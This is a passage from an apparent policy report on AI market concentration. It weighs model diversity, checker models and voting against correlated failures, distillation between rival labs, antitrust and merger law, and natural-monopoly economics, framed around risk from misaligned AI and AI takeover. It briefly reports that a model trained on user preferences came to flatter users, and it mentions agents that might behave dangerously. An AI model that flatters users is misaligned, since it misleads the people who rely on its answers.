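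Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose using models' written answers to measure how much the models differ. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. For each pair of models, they compressed two answers together, as in a zip file. If the joint file is hardly larger than one answer compressed alone, the answers share a lot of structure. They then shuffled the characters in each answer and repeated the comparison, which let them remove the effects of length and letter frequency. The result is a rough measure of how differently two models construct their answers, apart from what the answers mean.

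Tieman and Markou then checked whether this score predicted which pairs of models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. After they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning, the correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten tests, so pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer errors. The effect is small, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the pairs' rankings, and it shrank to about −0.11 when they used a better measure of meaning. A version of the score that removed each model's general tendencies predicted shared errors better, with correlations of roughly −0.25 to −0.34.

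They also used the score to choose groups of five models. Under majority vote, the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. Removing about one error in ten is useful, but the models' errors were still far from independent. Tieman and Markou suggest that the models differed little because developers' data and methods have converged. All the tests had fixed answers, so nobody yet knows whether the score would predict joint failures among agents that act over long periods.

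A good score on this measure would give a regulator weak evidence that two models fail separately, though better evidence than the fact that they come from different companies. The result depends on which two models are compared, so one provider's model can be a sound backup for one system and a poor backup for another. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also found blind spots shared by models with different architectures and ancestry, but could not identify their cause. A rule based only on known lineage would miss these blind spots.

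### How distillation makes rivals alike

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, gives rival models a common source without any agreement between their owners. The process doesn't identify which of the teacher model's outputs are mistaken, so the models trained on them can learn the same mistakes.

Small experiments confirm that a student model comes to resemble its teacher. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), training on a teacher's answers raised the similarity in meaning between student and teacher from 0.79 to 0.86 for a Qwen model and from 0.81 to 0.87 for a Llama model, where 1 would mean identical. The models were already much alike before this training. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) studied how models use software tools. Training on Claude's outputs raised the similarity between a student's habits and Claude's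 from 0.59 to 0.72 on the paper's scale, and slightly lowered the student's similarity to DeepSeek R1. This suggests that the student picked up Claude's own habits and didn't just get better at the task.

Both experiments measured how similarly the models behaved, not whether they made the same mistakes. It is reasonable to infer that a teacher's errors pass to its students, but how many do so is unknown.

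No one knows how common distillation between rivals is, either. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reported high levels in most of the models it tested, but not in Claude, Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao. It partly relied on prompts designed to trick models into misstating who made them, and some of those prompts may have caused the confusion they were meant to detect.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The agencies said this had gone on "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024 (Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*, 2026).

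China rejected the accusation the same week (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

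The two governments disagree about who did what and whether it was wrong. But China said in its reply that models commonly learn from one another, which matters more for the independence of AI systems. If so, the six Chinese companies and their American rivals may have far fewer separate lineages than expected, whether or not anyone broke a rule. This also complicates the finding of Goel and colleagues. They compared only models from different developers so that distillation within a company would not distort the trend, but that doesn't remove the influence of a teacher model that several companies used.

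### How much protection a second model buys

The most direct evidence on a second model used as a checker comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on statements that were either true or false, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both accept a false statement with probability:

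*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, 4% of false statements will get past both. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At those correlations, 9.8% and 8.2% would get past both. Making both models more accurate can help more than choosing them from different families. If each accepted only 15% of false statements, 6.8% would get past two models of the same family, assuming the same correlation of 0.36.

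The measured results were close to this example. Gorbett and colleagues judged what a model accepted by training simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. A second model caught many errors, but whether it came from the same family as the first made almost no difference.

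Voting gives similarly limited gains. Nogueira and colleagues found that a single AI-written program was fully correct 88% of the time, while a vote among programs from different models was correct 90% of the time with three programs and 91% with five. This was about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. But those votes were correct more often, 92% of the time with three programs and 94% with five, so using different models does not guarantee a more reliable result.

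Mixing models can also reduce accuracy if some are weaker than others. Chen found that a vote among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on a difficult general-knowledge test, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally good, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by around 3 points.

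In most of these tests, models fail on 5% to 40% of the items. A critical service needs far lower failure rates, and among these examples, only the missile programs of Ron and colleagues come close to such rates. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, and a vote among three failed on 131. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the others could easily outvote. The shared mistake about circles remained after voting because two programs that had it could outvote a third that didn't. The programs from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the trial cases never failed, so choosing the right developer would have worked better than voting across several.

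If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a vote among three of them would have failed, on average, less than once in a million inputs. Voting would then have improved reliability about a thousandfold, rather than the actual threefold.

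## What competition law can and cannot do for safety

Using several models instead of one can make a service somewhat more reliable, but only if there are several suppliers. Competition law is the only one of the three instruments that governments already use against AI companies. It has no provisions on misaligned AI, so any protection against AI takeover would be a by-product of protecting competition.

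### The American statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, one of the act's two main bans, covers agreements that restrain trade. A plaintiff must prove that at least two independent parties made an agreement and that it unreasonably restricts competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing between rivals, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, as Lawfare explains. If the plaintiff wins, the court can ban the agreement, and customers who overpaid can claim three times their losses. Price-fixers can also go to prison. The US government's case against Apple over e-book prices lasted from 2012 to 2016, including appeals.

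Section 1 does not cover a monoculture that arises without an agreement. If fifty banks separately choose the same model because it is the best, they have broken no law. Companies that want to work together have little official guidance on what is allowed. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and only began consulting on a replacement in February 2026.

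Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolisation. Since the Supreme Court's 1966 Grinnell decision, plaintiffs have had to prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market, which courts seldom find if its share is below half. They must also prove that the company gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck, for example through contracts that stop customers from using rivals.

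Courts can respond by banning the conduct or breaking up the company, but break-ups are rare and slow. The government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. In the Google search case, the government sued in 2020, won in 2024 and got a remedy in September 2025. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share some search data with rivals and banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for its Gemini AI app.

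The market can also change while a case is under way. In December 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, a judge ruled against the FTC because it had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. An AI case that took five years would face the same problem, because the leading model changes every few months.

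Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bans a company from buying another company, or its assets, if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. The government doesn't have to prove that harm is certain or that the buyer did anything wrong. Companies planning a large deal must notify the authorities and wait, usually for 30 days at first and for months if officials ask for more documents. Unless the companies give up the deal or agree to conditions, the government has to persuade a court to stop it. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in September 2020, the FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

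### The European rules

The European Union similarly bans agreements between rivals, and it also bans the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance alone is lawful, so the European Commission must prove both that a company is dominant and that it abused its position. It can order the company to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also order a break-up, but it has almost never used that power. These cases are at least as slow as American ones. The Commission opened its case about Google's Android licences in 2015 and decided it in 2018. Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reports that Google lost its final appeal in 2026.

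Merger control is faster. The Commission's first review takes 25 working days, and an in-depth review adds at least 90. The Commission can block a deal without going to court if it finds that the deal would significantly impede effective competition. But it normally reviews only deals in which the companies' turnover exceeds certain thresholds.

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties in advance for the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers. The Commission has to show that a company provides a listed service at a large enough scale and has broken a listed duty, but not that the conduct harmed competition. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above those of rivals. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. Court challenges still take years, but the duties apply in the meantime. The Commission named Apple a gatekeeper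 in 2023, and Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026) reports that Apple lost its court challenge in July 2026.

This is the European law best suited to a fast-moving industry. However, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) write in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that the Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

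### Rules set in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman want rules of this kind for the whole AI industry. They argue that AI can be regulated despite its rapid change, because the industry's four layers are fairly stable even as products change, and that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. They also doubt that open-source models can substitute for regulation, since these models depend on the same concentrated supply of chips and computing. Much of what they propose comes from the law of railways, telephones and electricity, industries in which governments long ago stopped relying on antitrust suits alone.

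Structural separation would keep any one company from owning every stage of AI production, but it wouldn't create the rivals within each stage that people would need to replace a misaligned system.

Utility-style regulation requires a company to serve all customers on fair terms, and sometimes limits its prices. It restrains a monopolist without ending the monopoly. Cheap, guaranteed access to the leading model would also give organisations less reason to use a second one.

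Interoperability rules, which require products to work with those of other companies, fit the safety argument better. Suppose a hospital's software could send the same requests to any of five models. If the model it used turned out to be misaligned, the hospital could switch to another within hours instead of rewriting its systems. People need to be able to switch to benefit from whatever differences exist between models, though the rule wouldn't make the models more different.

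A public option is a government-provided alternative to private services, such as a publicly funded model or data centre. It could add a separate lineage, which no court order in an antitrust case has ever done. A model that a public laboratory trained from scratch would add one, but a fine-tuned version of an existing open-weight model would not.

Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, make a narrower proposal based on the duty of non-discrimination. They are concerned that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models while competing with the customers who buy it. Businesses paid more than $37 billion for such access in 2025. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut the coding company Windsurf off from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd"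 to sell Claude to a company about to join a rival.

Ramzanali and Wheeler would ban model providers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service. A provider couldn't cut off a customer for competing with it elsewhere, slow down rivals' products while speeding up its own, or use customers' data to copy what they had built. They think Congress or the states could pass such a law.

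The proposal would protect firms that build applications, but those firms would still depend on the same few models. It could even encourage monoculture, because a coding company with a legal right to one provider's model would worry less about being cut off and so have less reason to make its product work with other models. In some cases, though, the rule might help diversity. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the coding tool Cursor lets users choose among many models, and that SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor. The combined company would have an incentive to favour Grok. To prevent this, a ban on favouritism would need to bind Cursor as well as the model provider.

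A duty to serve customers also has to allow for emergencies. Providers cut customers off to stop misuse, and might need to do so within minutes if a customer's AI agents began to behave dangerously. The word "unjust" in the proposal permits such cut-offs, but a statute would have to establish who decides whether a safety reason is genuine. Requiring providers to justify every cut-off beforehand would weaken one of the few controls people have over a model already in use.

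### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face shows how the merger rules work in practice. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay about $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

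The Justice Department can't rely on the concentration index described earlier, because Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face mainly distributes models, so the merger would combine few competing sales. The department would instead have to show that rival chip makers or model developers depend on Hugging Face, that Nvidia could make it less useful to them, and that doing so would be profitable. For example, Nvidia might arrange for models on the site to run best on its own chips. Courts have often found such predictions less convincing than evidence that two direct competitors are merging.

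Nvidia's promise of openness affects each step of that argument. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the promise will become the central issue in the reviews. If the promise were legally binding, a court might decide that it removed the threat to competition. The government could also accept it as a condition of the deal, but would then have to monitor Nvidia's conduct for years.

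The inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Bao's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn (2026) adds that officials are examining whether Nvidia offered larger supplies of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its leading executives, rather than buying the company. Two US senators asked in a letter whether Nvidia had chosen this arrangement to avoid antitrust law (*Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal*, 2026), and Stan reports that the Justice Department has been looking into the same question. If such deals escape review, a large developer could absorb a rival's staff and technology without formally merging with it.

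Hugging Face probably earns too little for the European Commission to review a merger involving it under the usual thresholds. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that the Commission can normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million worldwide. An alternative test has lower thresholds, but it still requires €100 million of sales across the EU and substantial sales in at least three member states, so Hugging Face probably fails that too.

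A member state can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission. But in September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that national authorities can't refer a merger they have no power to review under their own laws. The law firm Weil notes that seven authorities then withdrew requests for the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection.

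Italy's competition authority can "call in" certain deals below the usual thresholds. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the deal must raise concrete risks to competition and meet either one of Italy's two usual turnover tests or a test of €5 billion in combined worldwide turnover. In 2024, Italy used this power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai to the European Commission. Run:ai is a small Israeli company whose software helps data centres share out work among their chips. The Commission accepted the referral in October and approved the deal without conditions in December.

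Nvidia nevertheless sued to annul the decision to accept the referral. *Case T-15/25* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records Nvidia's arguments that Italy's loosely defined power, which the authority exercises after the fact and at its own discretion, cannot support a referral under the Illumina ruling, and that Italy made its request too late. The EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

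The ruling won't undo Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, but it could affect the Hugging Face deal. If the Commission wins, a country with call-in powers could refer that deal to the Commission, provided the country's own conditions are met. If Nvidia wins on its first argument, the Commission would probably lose that route, although national authorities could still use their own powers. If Nvidia wins only on the deadline, the ruling would matter much less, since another authority could act sooner. Either side could appeal.

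Blocking the Hugging Face deal would increase fragmentation only indirectly. An independent site might give new model developers a fairer chance to find users, whereas Nvidia might favour models that suit its chips. Bologa quotes a letter from ten civil society groups warning that Europe could swap dependence on a few models for dependence on one company's chips. But a court order blocking the deal would not immediately change the models on the site. A tampered model could still spread to thousands of organisations, whoever owned the site.

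The earlier Run:ai review shows how little weight merger law gives to this kind of concern. In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, objected that relying on a single chip supplier would make Europe less resilient. The Commission applied the legal test and approved the deal because customers would still have other software to choose from. The Institute may also have been right about resilience, but its objection did not address that test.

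### What competition law leaves untouched

Merger control comes closest to serving the safety goal of model diversity. If one frontier developer bought another, it would probably stop training one of the two model families, and a court could prevent that by blocking the merger. Bans on exclusive contracts can also keep customers free to try a second model. Competition law can therefore preserve existing independent systems, but it is much less able to create new ones.

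If 90% of hospitals, banks and power companies chose one developer's model because of its quality, without any merger or unfair contract, the developer would not have violated section 2 or the EU's rules on dominance. Yet according to the safety argument, this is the most dangerous situation. Economies of scale may or may not make it likely, but current law would provide no remedy if it happened.

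Even when a court finds a violation and breaks up a company, the successors may keep using the same model. When AT&T split up, each regional company took different telephone lines, but software can be copied. If a developer with 60% of the market became two companies with 30% each, both would need the model to stay in business, so the court would probably give each a copy. The concentration index would fall by 1,800 points when calculated by owner but would not change when calculated by model lineage. The successors might train different models later, but until then a flaw in the original could affect both.

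Remedies that require a dominant company to share data may make its rivals more alike. The Google judgment required Google to share some of its data to help competitors. A similar order against a dominant AI developer might require it to share training data or let rivals train on its model's outputs. That could lower prices and bring in new companies, but it would also give the rivals' models a common source, much as distillation does.

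Enforcers also do not aim for a particular number of AI systems. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, as saying that the United States was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and had no apparent problem with concentration. A market of five equal companies would count as highly concentrated under the merger guidelines, but those apply only when companies propose to merge. Two of the five could go bankrupt or stop training new models without anyone breaking the law.

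American courts once came closer to protecting the number of companies for its own sake. In 1966, the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together made only 7.5% of local sales, citing a trend towards fewer independent shops. The Court has never overruled that decision, but since the 1970s courts have mostly looked for harm to customers, such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality. A judge today would therefore be unlikely to block an AI merger on the older reasoning alone.

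Officials can take safety into account when they choose which cases to bring. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that Europe's top enforcer sees a link between competition and safety. The American authorities may have other priorities. When asked about Hugging Face, the Justice Department told reporters that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. In either place, concern about AI takeover might lead officials to open a case, but they could win it only by proving harm to competition.

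### The engineers who argued that competition was unsafe

The leading American decision on safety and antitrust is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding by forbidding members to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had provisionally chosen them for the job. The government sued in 1972, arguing that the rule was an agreement to suppress price competition and therefore violated section 1.

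The society did not deny that the rule restricted competition, but argued that customers who chose the cheapest engineer would get hasty and careless designs, which might make bridges and buildings dangerous. The trial judge ruled against the society without deciding whether this prediction was correct, and the Supreme Court held that the judge was right to do so.

The Court explained that the rule of reason is for deciding whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and does not let a defendant argue that competition itself is bad. By passing the Sherman Act, Congress had already judged that competition generally improves goods and services, including their safety. The Court accepted that this might not always be true, but said that allowing exceptions for every potentially dangerous product would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that needed an exemption had to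 ask Congress for it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies did so in 2026, seeking an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

The decision still allows some safety standards. The Court said that professional rules could be lawful if they regulated and promoted competition. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* points out that some Supreme Court opinions have judged professional self-regulation more leniently than they would similar agreements in other industries. Developers could probably agree on a common way to report test results, for instance, because this would help customers compare models. An agreement on the minimum price of a model would be much harder to defend, even if the developers promised to spend the extra money on safety.

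The companies in the case used safety to excuse a restraint on competition, whereas supporters of fragmentation want to use safety to attack concentration. The decision doesn't directly forbid that, but its reasoning makes it hard to justify. If a court may not ask whether competition is dangerous, it has no obvious basis for punishing a lawful monopoly for being dangerous. Either way, the judge would have to replace the legal test of harm to competition with a prediction about public safety.

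A court can consider safety in an antitrust case as an aspect of product quality. If a merger reduced the pressure on two developers to make their models reliable, customers would get a worse product, and the court could count that as harm to competition. This approach works poorly for the risk of AI takeover because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. A company might buy a cheap and capable model even if its use slightly increased the danger to everyone else. Competition between sellers would then give buyers what they wanted without reducing the danger.

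### What new legislation would have to add

Congress or the EU could make the independence of AI systems a legal goal in its own right. Some merger laws already include goals of this kind. EU law lets member states intervene in mergers to protect public security and media plurality, and British ministers can intervene in newspaper mergers for similar reasons. They don't have to show that customers would pay more. An equivalent law for AI could let a regulator block a deal because it would leave hospitals or electricity companies with too few independently built models.

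The law would also need to apply where there has been no merger and no misconduct. Britain offers a partial model, because its competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law. After a two-year investigation that began in 2007, the authority's predecessor made the airport company BAA sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two main Scottish airports. BAA completed the last sale in 2013. An AI law based on the same power would need quicker procedures, and it would have to test for dependence on one lineage instead of harm to competition, which is the British test.

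Turnover is a poor guide to which deals matter. Run:ai and Hugging Face both fell below the usual European thresholds, and a small laboratory with almost no revenue might own one of the few independent frontier models. A better trigger for review might be the computing power used to train a company's models, or the number of essential services that depend on them. The law would also have to cover arrangements where a company licenses a rival's technology and hires its staff.

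To measure how independent the models are, the regulator would need records of each model's lineage. Rivals could not safely exchange these records with each other, because doing so would reveal commercial secrets and might lead to an illegal agreement, but they could report them to the regulator in confidence. The regulator would still have to combine the records with tests of how the models fail.

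Remedies would have to apply to models as well as companies. If a court split up a dominant developer, it might let both successors use the existing model for a limited time and require each to train its own replacement from different sources. A regulator approving a merger might require the buyer to keep the target's models and research team separate, or sell them to someone who would continue the work. Such orders would be expensive, and a judge would struggle to check whether two training programmes were independent.

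A safety goal would also give dominant developers a new defence. A company could argue that it should stay large because a monopolist can be more careful, or that a proposed rival was too reckless to receive its technology. Under the 1978 decision, an American court can dismiss such arguments without deciding whether they are true. If a law made safety a goal of antitrust, someone would have to decide, so the law would need to state what evidence a company must produce and whether a regulator or a judge makes the final decision.

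## Economies of scale and limits on provider share

A law that keeps several AI developers in business costs little if the market would support them anyway. If one developer could serve the whole market more cheaply than several could, the government would have to restrict that developer or subsidize its rivals, year after year. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly, and they disagree about whether AI is one.

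### What makes a monopoly natural

Formally, a natural monopoly has subadditive costs. Let *C*(*Q*) be the cost of producing a quantity *Q*. Costs are subadditive if, however two firms divide the production into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂:

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. Once the factory is built, each ball costs very little to make. A second factory would be wasteful, and nobody would want to build it, because competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball and neither owner would recover the cost of building a factory.

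Suppose training an AI model costs $10 billion and serving every customer for a year costs $20 billion. One developer could supply the market for $30 billion, while two would need $40 billion because each must train a model. If the market grew until serving cost $200 billion, the second training run would add less than 5% to the total.

Goldstein and Salib point out that high fixed costs alone don't create a natural monopoly. When a ping-pong factory reaches capacity, for example, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. Data centres also reach capacity, but a developer can run another copy of a model on rented computers without training it again. AI models therefore probably do have subadditive costs, the strict test for a natural monopoly, meaning that one developer could serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Their better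 argument is that the waste from having several developers is small and shrinks quickly. The size of that waste is also what matters for fragmentation, because several developers can survive in a market that one could serve slightly more cheaply.

### The case for a single supplier

The law professor Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Training a system is expensive but answering a query is cheap, so the average cost per query falls as the system gains users. Narechania added that the first company to market collects user data before its rivals can, and uses it to improve its product.

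In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the most capable models. They also found economies of scope. With minor changes, a model that plans holidays can also check computer code, so one developer can serve many industries more cheaply than separate specialists could. Chips, private data and experienced researchers were scarce, and the leading companies already had them. Vipra and Korinek cited a projection that the computing cost of a single model would exceed the size of the US economy by 2036 if models kept growing at the same rate. That trend could not continue so long, but it shows how fast the cost of entry was rising.

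Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where training was cheaper and more engineers had the necessary skills. They proposed utility-style regulation for the frontier, with quality standards that would include safety.

### How cheaply rivals can follow

Goldstein and Salib reply that a company can come second for much less than it costs to come first. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer with a fraction of the leader's budget can get close to the leader's results. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in late 2024, outperformed GPT-4. Its training run cost about $5 million, excluding the research that made it possible, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib argue that the railways would not have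 been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models were still only a few months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the best open-weight models on an index that combines many tests, then looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) instead measured the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months, which meant that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

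More companies are also competing. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number whose models were the best available at their price rose from 2 to 8, and a developer typically kept that position for only a few months.

Over the same 27 months, the OECD's index of model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80%. That is equivalent to halving about once a year. Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because costs fell as well and a monopolist whose costs are falling will usually cut its prices somewhat. The OECD also notes that AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the cost of getting a job done may rise even as the price per token falls. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers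 measure and charge for use.)

Spending has become more concentrated despite this entry. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of what businesses spent on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Menlo, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these figures. It found that open models accounted for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. A Chinese newspaper account of the study, 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones.

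Customers pay more than five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, although many open models are only months behind. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and can see what its customers buy, reported in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that, as of July 2026, demand for cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic. This looks much like the market Vipra and Korinek expected, with few providers at the frontier and many behind it.

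Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They also described investors' fears that models would become interchangeable and profits would collapse. If that happened, Goldstein and Salib would be right about prices, but developers would have less money to train new frontier models, and some might stop.

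Fast following may also do less for safety than for prices. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If followers catch up through distillation, they prevent a single company from monopolizing the market, but competing companies' models become more alike.

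### User data and self-improvement

Narechania's argument about data has weakened since 2022. Developers once improved models mainly by training them on more text. Goldstein and Salib explain that since late 2024 developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a hard problem and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems with answers that a computer can check, and a developer can write those without any customers. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, as it did in 2025 when it made one of OpenAI's models flatter users.

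Vipra and Korinek already considered the data advantage minor in 2023, so there is little dispute about it, but agents might make it matter more. OpenRouter gives customers access to models from dozens of developers, and its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that automated agents sent 79% of the tokens on the platform in November 2026. Records of agents succeeding or failing at real jobs are closer to what reinforcement learning needs than records of chats are. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again if training moves from virtual tasks to physical work, such as an electrician's.

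A more serious concern is a feedback loop that does not depend on customers, in which models improve themselves. Vipra and Korinek noted that if models could do this, even a little at a time, technological change would become so fast that only companies investing still more could keep a lasting lead. The OECD now includes self-improving models among the risks to competition. With such models, a three-month lag would mean a growing difference in ability, because the leader would accomplish more in each three months than in the last.

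So far the leading providers have not shut out everyone else. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI in October 2026, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expects a three-way race between SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. But he credits SpaceXAI with an "immense compute advantage", so its success is little evidence of whether a company with far less compute could do the same.

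### The value of some market power

Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that a little monopoly power may be good for customers. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on innovation, they argue that companies innovate most when they have enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from a new product. The AI market might already be close to this point. About four developers can charge extra for the best models, but only until the followers catch up a few months later. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the best policy may be to do nothing for now.

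Pricing in 2026 fits that description fairly well. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for business customers who had used up their purchased tokens, and OpenAI saw an opening and was more flexible. Anthropic needed some market power to take that line, and it risked losing customers because it had a close rival.

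Truth on the Market's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* makes a related argument against intervening before anyone has shown harm. It draws on legal scholar Jonathan Barnett's warning that regulators might ban partnerships and investments that help young AI companies compete. The same objection applies to a share limit, since it would bind a successful provider that had done nothing wrong.

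These arguments rest on a policy's effects on prices, quality and the pace of innovation. People who want fragmentation as protection against takeover might accept higher prices and slower progress in return, and some of them would welcome slower progress. Goldstein and Salib describe the policy's economic harms, but they don't show these people that the harms outweigh the protection.

### What three more developers would cost

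Goldstein and Salib consider training cheap relative to the size of the market. They compare about $1 billion to train GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion to serve OpenAI's users and $13 billion in annual revenue. On those numbers, training GPT-5 cost less than a tenth of a year's revenue.

The figures for 2026 are less reassuring. 岳 reports Menlo's estimate that developers are spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models, or 58% of the $176.8 billion a year that businesses spend on deploying them. The comparison is rough because Menlo leaves out consumer subscriptions and counts all development, whereas Goldstein and Salib count a single training run. But a developer that stopped working on its next model would lose its place at the frontier within months, so Menlo's broader figure better measures the cost of staying there.

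Suppose three frontier developers account for all $102.5 billion, and serving customers costs half of what businesses spend on deployment, or about $88 billion. A government that wanted six frontier developers could either let total development spending double or have six companies split the existing amount.

| Billions of dollars a year | Three developers | Six, each with the same budget as before | Six dividing the old total |
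|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 102.5 | 205 | 102.5 |
| Serving customers | 88 | 88 | 88 |
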